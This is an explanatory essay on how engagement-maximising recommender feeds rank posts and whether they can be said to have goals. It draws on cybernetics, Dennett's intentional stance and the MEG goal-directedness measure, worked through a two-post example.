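# Do Engagement-Maximising Systems Have Goals? Opaque Optimisation, Intention and Human Oversight

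## How an engagement-maximising system works and why it is opaque

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a user will see next from far more than anyone could look through. Social media feeds, video sidebars and product suggestions in online shops run on such systems. Large social platforms rank items mostly by how likely the user is to do something measurable with them, such as watching them to the end, liking them or commenting on them. This activity is usually called engagement, and a system that ranks items to increase it is an engagement-maximising system.

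Users often say that a feed "wants" to keep them scrolling. That could be loose talk about the company, which earns more when people stay. It could describe a formula that engineers wrote, in which case changing the formula would change what the feed does. Or it could be literally true, if the trained system has come to favour some end that nobody wrote down. Rewriting the formula might then leave much of the behaviour in place. A court deciding who is responsible, or an engineer deciding what to fix, would start in a different place in each case, and telling the cases apart requires some knowledge of how the system works.

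### From candidate pool to ranked feed

In 2025 Meta, TikTok and Google sued California over a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, and filed sworn declarations on how their feeds work. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California drew on these declarations in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He let the state enforce the law, reasoning that such feeds reflect users' interests and express no message of the platform's own. The three companies asked an appeals court in September to block enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

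Platforms apply their content rules first. YouTube's recommender excludes videos that the company has removed under its Community Guidelines, TikTok keeps videos that break its rules out of the pool for its "For You" feed, and Meta filters out what it calls "problematic items". People wrote these rules, which do not depend on the viewer.

The remaining items are still far too many to score while a user waits, so a fast, rough step cuts them down to a candidate pool. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan puts the pool's usual size at a few hundred items. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,700 for X, formerly Twitter, including posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. The documentation X published with its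 feed code in May 2026 explains how the system chooses posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

Trained models then estimate what the user would do with each candidate. Meta's declaration lists p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion) among others, where p stands for probability. X predicts fifteen actions, four of them negative: marking a post "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. The estimates come from records of past behaviour. In Narayanan's summary, the method predicts what a user will do from what similar users did with similar posts. By his account, very little human insight into what makes a good recommendation goes into the ranking itself, although social media companies have hired hundreds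 of psychologists.

A short formula turns the predictions into a single ranking score. In X's notation it is

Final Score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

that is, multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results. Likes and reposts carry positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones. Some corrections follow. X lowers the score of an author who has already appeared, for instance, and in the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, a reply from a stranger keeps only 0.5625 of its score under the default settings (0.75 for being a reply, times 0.75 for coming from outside the user's network). The system sorts the posts by score, runs a last set of filters and mixes in the advertisements.

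### Two posts and one weight

Suppose two posts remain in the pool. Post A is a short cooking clip, and Post B is a complaint about parking on the user's street. The engineers have set the weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 0.5 for finishing the post, so A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.50. B scores 1.10 by the same formula.

| | p(like) | p(comment) | p(finish) | Score with comment weight 10 | Score with comment weight 1 |
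|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.38 |

The system ranks the parking complaint first. If an engineer cuts the comment weight from 10 to 1, the cooking clip ranks first instead. The order flips at a weight of about 1.43, though the user, the posts and the models have not changed.

The probabilities here are inflated. Narayanan notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with only a little over 5% even on TikTok. The weight of 10 is modest, though. Bekavac and Mayer cite weights from Twitter's 2023 release that made one reply worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author then responded to it in some way.

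In a feed that ranks posts using predictions such as p(comment), engineers train the prediction model to be accurate. The training rewards it equally for correctly predicting a comment and correctly predicting silence, and does not reward it for causing comments. The push towards engagement comes afterwards, from a few lines of hand-written code that multiply the predictions by weights, add the results and sort the posts by score.

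### Logging, retraining and A/B tests

Over weeks, the platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and engineers retrain the models on the logs. The logs contain reactions only to posts that an earlier version of the system showed. If a comment weight of 10 keeps putting parking complaints on top, next month's models will learn much more about how people react to parking complaints than to cooking posts. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, treats this as a practical limit, on the grounds that a model that only imitates past displays cannot do better than the system that produced them.

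Companies decide which version to keep by running A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a seven-day test on Kwai, a short-video app, in Brazil, where 7.32% of devices got the new version and a control group of 14.64% kept the old one. Time spent per device rose by 0.37% and the number of users still active on day seven by 0.19%. Tencent's engineers report in *TGR* (2026) that they tested a new retrieval component on 6% of live traffic for two weeks, then rolled it out to everyone except a small group held back to measure its long-term effect. They found that the long-term gains were larger and steadier than in the test.

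Effects of a fraction of a percent decide which versions of the feed are kept, and some of those effects are on quantities that the models never predict. For example, the two-post formula has no term for whether a user will open the app next Tuesday, but a version of the feed can be kept because people who had it were more likely to do so.

### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, some platforms have begun replacing parts of this pipeline with single large models built like language models. Kuaishou's OneRec goes furthest, generating a code that identifies a video instead of scoring a pool of videos. The engineers first give every video a three-part code, running from coarse to fine, based on its content and on which videos the same people watch. One half of the model takes in the user's history, which can run to 100,000 videos in compressed form. The other half produces a code piece by piece,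 the way a chatbot produces words, and a lookup turns the code into a video.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the codes of videos that users actually watched. In the second, the engineers use reinforcement learning, which means adjusting a system according to rewards for its own outputs. For a sample of 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos each. A second network gives every one of them a reward r, and the training compares each reward with the rest of its group:

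A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Videos with a positive A become more likely in future, and those with a negative A less likely.

The reward comes from what the OneRec team calls the P-Score, a learned, personalised number that replaces the weighted sum. The team had found that setting the weights by hand was inaccurate, and Kuaishou had hundreds of competing goals to balance. Engineers still choose how much each kind of engagement counts when they train the P-Score network, but their choice now affects the feed less directly. In the two-post feed, an engineer edits one number and A and B swap places at the next request. With OneRec, the engineer would have to retrain the reward network, let reinforcement learning shift the generator, and then check whether cooking clips had gained on parking complaints. OneRec's generator also does more than forecast engagement, because its training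 directly favours outputs that earn a high predicted-engagement score.

In mid-2025 OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's two main apps, where it raised time spent by 0.54% and 1.24%. Hybrid systems are more common. In Kwai's Brazilian app, a generative model supplies candidates that make up 57% of what users see, but ordinary ranking stages still order them. Tencent's generator likewise passes up to 500 candidates per request to the older ranking stages. X instead makes its predictions with a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) adapted from its Grok model, and still combines them in a weighted sum. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps, in a remark quoted by Bekavac and Mayer. Much of the industry therefore still uses a weighted sum in late 2026, though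 people set less and less of each system by hand.

### Short and long horizons

A feed that picks whatever will get the best response right now differs from one that plans for the month. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the second kind with a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state, usually a summary of the user's recent behaviour. It takes an action, which is a recommendation. The user's response moves the system to a new state and yields a reward, typically clicks or likes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count, so that the quantity to raise is

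R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next response matters, and the system has a short horizon. As γ approaches 1, the system can score higher by giving up some engagement now for more later. In the earlier example of two posts, with the comment weight at 10, B scores 1.10 tonight and A scores 0.50. Suppose a user who sees the cooking clip (A) will return tomorrow for a session worth 1.00, while one who sees the parking complaint (B) will stay away. A short-horizon system still shows B, but a system with γ above 0.6 shows A.

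The short-horizon kind is well documented. X's published formula contains only predicted reactions to the post being ranked, and Meta's sworn description has the same form. Narayanan explains that this design is so common because a platform gets feedback on every post within seconds, while nobody has a good way to trace a user's return next month to the choice to show one post tonight.

There is less evidence that recommenders optimise over long horizons. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that major platforms, including Facebook, had begun to incorporate recommenders based on reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning does not necessarily involve a long horizon. OneRec, for example, uses it to reward each video only for the engagement predicted for that video. YouTube's vice-president of engineering declared under oath that its recommender is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".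 This could describe long-horizon reinforcement learning, a short-horizon model trained to predict answers to satisfaction surveys, or a practice of keeping only the versions that do well on retention in A/B tests. It is unclear from the court's summary which is meant. The last possibility requires no foresight in the model. Each model predicts only the next response, but the company selects among models by their results over weeks, so the product as a whole comes to serve the longer horizon.

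### Objective, learned goal and company purpose

"The feed wants me to stay" could refer to the system's objective, the company's purpose or a learned goal. The objective is the numerical quantity that developers train or configure the system to raise. In the example, it is the weighted sum, with weights of 1, 10 and 0.5. Each prediction model also has its own training objective, which is accuracy. The company purpose is what the firm hopes to get from the system, such as advertising revenue or growth. The learned goal is whatever the trained system itself tends towards, which may match neither the objective nor the company purpose.

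The system's objective differs from the firm's purpose because a firm cannot rank posts by revenue. Narayanan describes engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for aims that no one can connect to a single post. How well it also represents what users value is a separate question. In 2012 YouTube changed its objective from clicks to expected watch time, after ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails, but its business aims presumably stayed much the same. Facebook's 2018 formula took a weighted sum of predicted interactions and adjusted the result for how close the user was to the person posting. The company said that it wanted more posts from friends and family and fewer from brands. If people really do engage more with their friends, the adjustment should have been redundant, because the predictions would already have reflected that pattern. Narayanan interprets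 it as a deliberate departure from maximising engagement, made in the hope of long-term satisfaction that the system could not measure.

The learned goal is harder to identify. Suppose that posts naming a neighbour drew many comments in the logs, so the p(comment) model gives such posts high probabilities. The feed will then tend to show posts that name neighbours. Nobody wrote this tendency into the objective, and it isn't part of the company's purpose. While people keep commenting on such posts, the tendency and the objective favour the same posts, so no one can distinguish the two by looking at the feed. But if the whole street tires of the parking quarrel and stops replying, the objective no longer favours post B, while the model will keep ranking it first until it is trained on new logs. Whether such a tendency counts as a goal depends on how one defines a goal.

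### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot tell how a system arrived at an output. The owner may be keeping the explanation secret. The person asking may lack the skill to read it. Or the system may work at such a large scale, and so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot find an explanation short enough to read. All three reasons apply to posts A and B, at different points.

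X keeps its ranking weights secret. Its 2025 code names 30 of them, each with a default value of 0.0, and X stores the real values elsewhere. With those defaults, the formula would give both A and B a score of zero. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead-ends, where the live system depends on a model, a list or a setting that is missing from the release. They accept that there are reasons for some of these, such as trade secrets and the risk that spammers would exploit published rules. Convenience is another reason. Twitter left the engagement formula out of its first code release in 2023 because engineers changed the weights too often to store them there, and the company had to publish the formula separately. Narayanan concluded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that how a platform configures its system matters more to the public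 than the code does.

Lack of skill is barely an obstacle to understanding the example, which needs only school arithmetic, but it is an obstacle to checking that a real feed works the same way. X's 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines, some of which are no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings in old code that the current product never reaches. They concede that without a check for this, their method would have reported mechanisms that X no longer runs.

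Complexity begins with the table's first three columns. An engineer with every weight and every line of code still cannot find a place where someone decided that the parking complaint has a 0.08 chance of a comment and the cooking clip 0.01. These figures come from a network whose internal numbers were set by training. Even older, simpler methods had this property. Narayanan describes one that sorts films by hidden attributes that behave much like "funny" or "informative" but have only meaningless labels.

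This third kind of opacity is increasingly replacing the first. Facebook's 2010 formula had hand-set values for photos and text, and anyone who obtained them could have read the company's preferences directly. X now says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature". Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (January 2026) that political preferences once visible in the source code now sit inside the trained model, which has learned that anger holds attention. He may be right, but, as his argument implies, outsiders cannot confirm it from the code. In May X added a miniature trained model to its release, so outsiders can at least run the two main stages, retrieval and ranking, and see the output. The content rules have become opaque in the same way. In the 2025 code, a language model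 can label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release does not include the definitions of those labels.

Narayanan objects to calling recommenders black boxes, and the objection holds for how a feed works in general, which can be explained in a few paragraphs. Individual outputs and the effects of a change are hard to explain. For example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. That did not mean two to four times as many readers, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then reacts to their responses. According to Narayanan, only Twitter could know the real figure, and only if it had run an A/B test.

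## Goals as patterns in behaviour, and how they are measured

Someone who cannot interpret the neural network behind a feed can still observe what the feed shows. If behaviour alone were enough to determine whether a system has a goal, opacity would matter much less, and the same test could be applied to a cat, a torpedo and a recommender. Scientists and philosophers have been trying to develop such a test since the 1940s.

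### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside what happens inside it. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and they defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though someone made it for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards a particular final state.

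The torpedo reaches the ship by negative feedback. Signals from the ship show how far off course the torpedo is, and the torpedo steers to reduce this error. In positive feedback, some of the output is added back to the input, as in an amplifier, without correcting any error. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback at some point, although a snake striking at a frog moves too fast to use any once the strike has begun. They also distinguished behaviour that involves prediction, such as a cat chasing a mouse by running towards where the mouse is going to be.

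An engagement-maximising feed fits this scheme badly. A thermostat set to 20°C stops heating at 20°C, but the feed with the cooking clip and the parking complaint has no level of engagement at which it would stop. Over months it can behave more like the amplifier. If complaints at the top of the feed attract comments, and those comments raise next month's predictions for complaints, the feed will show more of them. The training of the prediction model does involve negative feedback. If the model gives the parking complaint a 0.08 chance of a comment and only three users in a hundred comment, training lowers the estimate towards 0.03. By the 1943 definition, then, the training has a purpose, which is accurate prediction, but it is hard to identify a purpose in the ranking that users complain about. One could call the highest attainable engagement the goal and the shortfall the error, but no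 part of the feed measures that shortfall.

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were far too broad. He noted that even a still object behaves, on their definition, if the things around it move. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January would have that breakdown as its purpose, because it has reached a final condition correlated with another event. Putting a weight in a roulette wheel would give the wheel a purpose too. The definition also excludes some purposeful behaviour, because it requires a real object for the behaviour to be correlated with, and people often look for things that aren't there.

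In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They widened their scheme to include passive purposeful objects, such as a compass needle, instead of trying to exclude the weighted wheel. They also insisted that observers should recognise purpose from an object's behaviour, without speculating about its structure.

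Later versions of the theory also required a system to reach its final state from many starting points (plasticity) and to return to it after disturbances (persistence). The body's control of water in the blood, which stays at around 90%, meets these requirements. The philosopher Mark Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that a marble in a bowl does too, since it rolls back to the bottom wherever you push it. Ernest Nagel, who defended this kind of theory, admitted that without some further condition it would cover "well nigh all processes" and so distinguish nothing. He suggested that two or more independent variables must govern the system. Bedau replies that a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets this condition but has no goal.

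Bedau also rejects the idea that the marble has a goal only if somebody cares where it ends up. On that view, animals' goals would depend on human interest, even in species nobody has discovered. Nor does a person who wants the marble to return to the bottom thereby give it a goal. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive test will work, because goals involve some notion of what is good. An alternative was to ask whether attributing a goal to the marble helps predict its behaviour beyond what plain physics already predicts.

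### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it depends on what you are interested in, like whether someone has talent or style. Dennett uses prediction to keep something of both views.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, you work from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, as you would for a rock sliding down a hill. With the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict what their computers will do. With the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought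 to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. You start by assuming that it is perfectly rational and lower that estimate as you see it make mistakes.

All three stances apply to the feed in principle. An observer taking the physical stance would trace the currents through a data centre, which nobody could do in practice. With the design stance, the observer would apply the ranking formula, which puts the parking complaint above the cooking clip. With the intentional stance, the observer would say that the feed shows the complaint because it wants the user's attention and believes that this user is likely to comment on parking.

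Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and well, so it makes no sense to ask whether a system that the strategy predicts very well also has real beliefs. He also saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. But he excluded cases where the strategy adds no predictive power. You could treat a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is, and your predictions would always be right, but you could have made them without the strategy. The same reasoning rules out the marble.

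This makes goals depend on an observer's best available prediction, and observers differ. *The intentional stance*, a page on Lancaster University's website, quotes Dennett's story about this problem. In it, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones days ahead from the motion of particles, without ever treating anyone as a buyer or a seller. Dennett thought that, by tracking only the particles, they would still miss what different orders to buy shares have in common. A broker could place the same order by telephone or in writing, in any number of different wordings, and the market would respond in the same way.

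The feed is a modest example of this. The parking complaint ranks first whether the comment weight is 2, 10 or 27. An engineer can predict this correctly by recalculating the scores for each weight, but someone who simply expects the feed to put first whatever people react to can predict it for all three without recalculating.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to say when such a pattern exists in the world and not only in the mind of the person who sees it. His example is six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all as black bars on a white background, but with different amounts of random noise. Sending one of the pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" followed by a list of the exceptions takes far fewer bits. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions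 is so long that this method saves no bits, and nobody can see the bars.

On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find it. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that were always there but that people miss. Dennett called this a mild realism. It lies between the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs must be actual structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in how an observer sees it.

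The definition also allows imperfect patterns, which matters because feeds are noisy. Suppose a log records 1,000 occasions on which a feed chose between two posts. If the choices were random, recording them would take 1,000 bits. But suppose the feed picked the more engaging post 80% of the time, and the reader already knows which post was more engaging each time. The rule "it picked the more engaging one, with these exceptions" then shortens the record to about 722 bits, plus a few to state the rule. So there is a real pattern, even though the rule is wrong on one occasion in five.

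### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that these accounts left out the mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he contrasts a thirsty person with a lawn that is "thirsty" because nobody has watered it. The person is in a state that is really about something, a property philosophers call intentionality, while the lawn only behaves as if it were in such a state. Searle argued that if as-if intentionality counted as real, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom.

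Part of Dennett's answer follows from the case of the lectern. Saying that a lawn wants water predicts nothing beyond what "dry grass wilts" already predicts, so the lawn and the stream are excluded, and the account does not attribute minds to everything. The other part is more radical, since it denies that even people have intrinsic intentionality. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett describes a vending machine made to accept American quarters and later moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Whether the machine in Panama is correctly detecting the local coin or mistaking it for a quarter depends on what people are using it for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thought that human beliefs are in the same position, with natural selection in the place of the machine's owners. Similarly, jbkjr suggests that a person's sense of having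 beliefs and desires comes from one part of the mind taking the intentional stance towards the rest.

People who are more certain of their own thirst than of any theory about it will not accept this, and the dispute is still open. Its outcome makes no difference to what anyone should expect the feed to show next. But if Searle is right, being able to predict a feed well by assuming "it wants attention" is no evidence that the feed wants anything in the way that a thirsty person wants water. Dennett would reply that people don't have the kind of wanting Searle has in mind either.

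### Does "it wants attention" predict anything?

On Dennett's view, whether the feed has a goal is a practical question. It depends on whether assuming that the feed wants attention lets us predict anything that we couldn't predict by assuming that it sorts posts by a score. The table compares the two assumptions in four situations, using the parking complaint and the cooking clip.

| Situation | "It wants attention" | Formula and models | Which does better |
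|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer cuts the comment weight from 10 to 1 | No clear prediction | Cooking clip moves to the top | Formula |
| The street tires of the parking quarrel | Complaint drops at once | Complaint stays on top until retraining | Formula |
| The complaint will put the user off returning tomorrow | Feed shows the cooking clip | A short-horizon feed shows the complaint | Formula |
| The company tests two new versions of the feed | It keeps the one that holds people longer | No prediction | "It wants attention" |

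A defender of the intentional stance can explain the failures by revising the beliefs and desires attributed to the feed. They might say that its belief about the street is outdated, or that it wants attention tonight and doesn't care about tomorrow. Such revisions are legitimate, because people also have outdated beliefs and short-sighted desires. But choosing the right revision requires knowing when the engineers retrain the model and what the formula leaves out. The predictions then come from the design stance, and talking about beliefs and desires adds nothing to them.

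The comparison looks different to a user, who has never seen the weights or the probabilities. "It sorts by a score" doesn't help the user predict the feed, since any order could result from sorting by some score. "It wants my attention" at least gives the user reason to expect that lingering over one parking complaint will bring more of them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the general point in a comment on jbkjr's summary that programmers are less likely than laypeople to treat a laptop as a person because they know better how it works. But engineers are losing some of this advantage with feeds. To predict what a generative recommender such as OneRec will do, an engineer may have to ask what a system trained on that reward would "try" to do.

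The last row of the table concerns a different system from the other three. There, the feed and the people who test and replace it together keep pursuing attention. Anyone who knows how the company judges its A/B tests can guess which way next month's formula will change. "It wants attention" therefore describes the product over a year quite well, but describes one night's ranking poorly.

### Measuring the fit

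"Predicts well" is vague. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a numerical measure based directly on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance you can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is optimising a given utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or right. To apply the method to the feed, we can assume that it shows one of two posts at each request, and that half of the users engage more with the cooking clip and half with the parking complaint. The calculation starts with a causal model of the feed's information (which user made the request), its decision (which post to show) and the outcome (more or less engagement). The next step is to hypothesise a goal, here +1 for the more engaging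 outcome and −1 for the other.

The hypothesis has to yield predictions, and it would be unfair to predict perfect play, since a clumsy agent may still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that is possible, and for each level take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single choice it gives the rule

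P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

where β stands for how reliably the system goes for the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better post becomes nearly certain. MEG takes whichever of these predictions fits the actual behaviour best and compares it with a blind guess among the n options:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(actual choice) − log(1/n)]

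With two posts and logarithms to base 2, a blind guess scores −1 bit. If the feed picks the more engaging post with frequency q, and the hypothesis predicts that post with probability p, the average comes to

q × log₂ p + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p) + 1

This is highest when p equals q. For a feed that picks the more engaging post 80% of the time, it is 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) + 1, or about 0.28 bits.

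| How often the feed picks the more engaging post | Goal-directedness towards engagement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues report 0.19 and 0.69 for the equivalent mice because they use natural logarithms. The 0.28 bits also match the saving per choice in the log, which shrank by 278 bits over 1,000 choices. In this simple case, the measure is Dennett's compression test applied to one description.

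The bottom two rows look odd because a feed that always picks the duller post scores as high as one that always picks the livelier one. Their scores match because both results are very unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign to the score of any system that does worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity.

A system can behave predictably and still score zero. A feed that shows everyone the parking complaint is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero for engagement because it picks the more engaging post only half of the time. MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility. Doubling the utility function leaves it unchanged, just as doubling all the ranking weights leaves the order of posts unchanged. The maximum score rises with the number of options, because a larger choice leaves room for more evidence. A feed that picks one post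 from 512 could score up to 9 bits per choice. No system can score above zero for something it can't affect, so a feed has no measurable goal regarding tomorrow's weather.

The company's purpose is advertising revenue. If the feed affects revenue only through how long people watch, then by one of the paper's theorems its score for watching time must be at least as high as its score for revenue. These scores therefore could not show that the feed's goal is revenue and that watching time is only a means to it.

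In the experiments, a simulated walker had to cross a 4 by 10 grid to a goal in the corner without falling off a cliff, while wind pushed it towards the edge 30% of the time. When the researchers made more of its moves random, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero, as it should. When they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward also fell. The walker was still playing perfectly, but success at an easy task is weak evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when the method instead searched for the best-fitting utility function. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better than the one it had been trained on. The same might well be true of a feed. If it gets most of its engagement from quarrels about parking, "get people arguing about parking" could fit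 its behaviour better than "raise engagement", even though nobody specified that goal.

This test is hard to run on a real platform from the outside. The calculation requires knowing what would have happened if the feed had chosen differently, but a log contains only users' reactions to the posts they saw. The company can find out by showing posts at random to some users. Researchers with only the logs can't, and MacDermott and colleagues say that observational data are not enough. They also warn that the calculation may be intractable for large systems.

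Two earlier proposals use related ideas. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, compares two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent pursuing some goal, or that it is "just a device" that maps inputs to outputs. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the method favours simple goals, allows for occasional random moves by the agent, and gives a probability that the system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and uses interventions to test for this. Suppose that engineers switch off comments under parking posts. The trained ranking model still predicts comments and keeps the complaint on top, so it fails the test on its own, though it passes when its monthly retraining is counted as part of the system.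 MacDermott and colleagues object that this method only answers yes or no, and that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them.

### No cheese, black holes and second mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses variations on the mouse example to argue that no such measure can be objective. In one variation there is no cheese, so every route is equally good, and a mouse searching hard for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. MEG gives both zero. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that zero means there is no evidence of a goal, not that there is evidence against one. That seems right, but it means the measure would miss a goal the system has no chance to act on. If a feed served someone who never comments, it would score zero for the goal of getting comments, even if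 it was built to pursue that goal.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever path it chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how one sets up the model. The equivalent for the feed is a user who spends exactly an hour on the app every evening, regardless of what is on it. The feed has no goal if we measure total time, because nothing it does changes the hour, but it may score highly if we measure which posts the user finishes. A later proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, deals with some of these cases by first estimating what a system is capable of and then asking how much of that capability it uses. This helps with weak systems, but one still has to decide which outcome to measure.

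Granularity is a more serious problem. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, food, or to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese only if it can eat it today. Any goal one can describe has an alternative with one more condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide between the two. The same problem arises if we say the feed's goal is comments, since the goal could be comments on any post, comments from this user, or comments before midnight. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. In the extreme case, any system with fixed responses scores the maximum if its own actions are taken as the goal, as the feed that shows everyone the parking complaint would if its goal were to show everyone that complaint. They avoid this by measuring goals over outcomes in the world, but someone still has to choose the outcomes.

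The last variation adds a second mouse. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other is doing, and they move at the same time. If they are competing, a mouse that walks away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or might be bluffing, and the other has to work out which. The causal diagram now contains loops, which the standard method does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Feeds always have such loops, since the people who post adapt to the ranking and the ranking adapts to what they post. One can measure a feed over a single day while holding the posters' behaviour fixed, but the score might no longer be accurate once they adjust.

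Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept such measures as practical tools, provided that the assumptions are explicit. David Abel and colleagues make a similar but more general claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether something is an agent can be judged only relative to a reference frame, which specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals count as goals, and how much change counts as adapting.

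The term "frame" comes from physics, where it implies less subjectivity than "eye of the beholder" does. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, once someone has specified the feed, the users, the outcome and the period, others can check whether the feed scores 0.28 bits or zero. They can still dispute whether the frame suits the purpose. A frame that includes only the ranking model suits an engineer looking for a current fault, but it would suit a regulator badly if the concern were how the product changes over a year.

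### Two goals that fit the same data

Even in a fixed frame, two quite different goals can fit the same behaviour equally well. A company might say that its feed shows people what they like, while a critic says that it shows whatever holds their attention. The two goals usually favour the same posts, because people tend to stay with posts they like. If the post that holds attention longer is also the better liked one in every pair in the log, both hypotheses predict the same choices and get the same score, however long the log is.

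They differ on posts like the parking complaint, which a user may read to the end, answer angrily and wish they had never seen. Suppose someone surveys users on which post in each pair they would rather have seen, and the feed picks the attention-holding post 80% of the time, whether or not users prefer it. How far the scores differ depends on how many pairs in the data are ones where users prefer the other post. In the table, a minus sign marks results worse than chance.

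| Share of pairs in which the goals conflict | "Hold attention" | "Show people what they like" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 1% | 0.28 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 10% | 0.28 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 50% | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0.28 bits | −0.28 bits |

If only one pair in a hundred is conflicting, the log would not settle the dispute between the critic and the company. A test made up only of conflicting pairs would settle it quickly, but the sign is essential here. Without it, both hypotheses would score 0.28 again, because a feed that reliably avoids what people like is as predictable as one that reliably selects it.

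An engineer may be able to skip the test by reading the code. The formula in the two-post example has no term for what users would say they like, so if nothing else in the system measures it, "hold attention" is more likely to predict new cases correctly. The answer is less clear for X's formula, because a large enough penalty for predicted blocks and "not interested" clicks would rank the parking complaint lower. Where a trained network has replaced the formula, as in OneRec, an engineer can no longer read the answer off the code.

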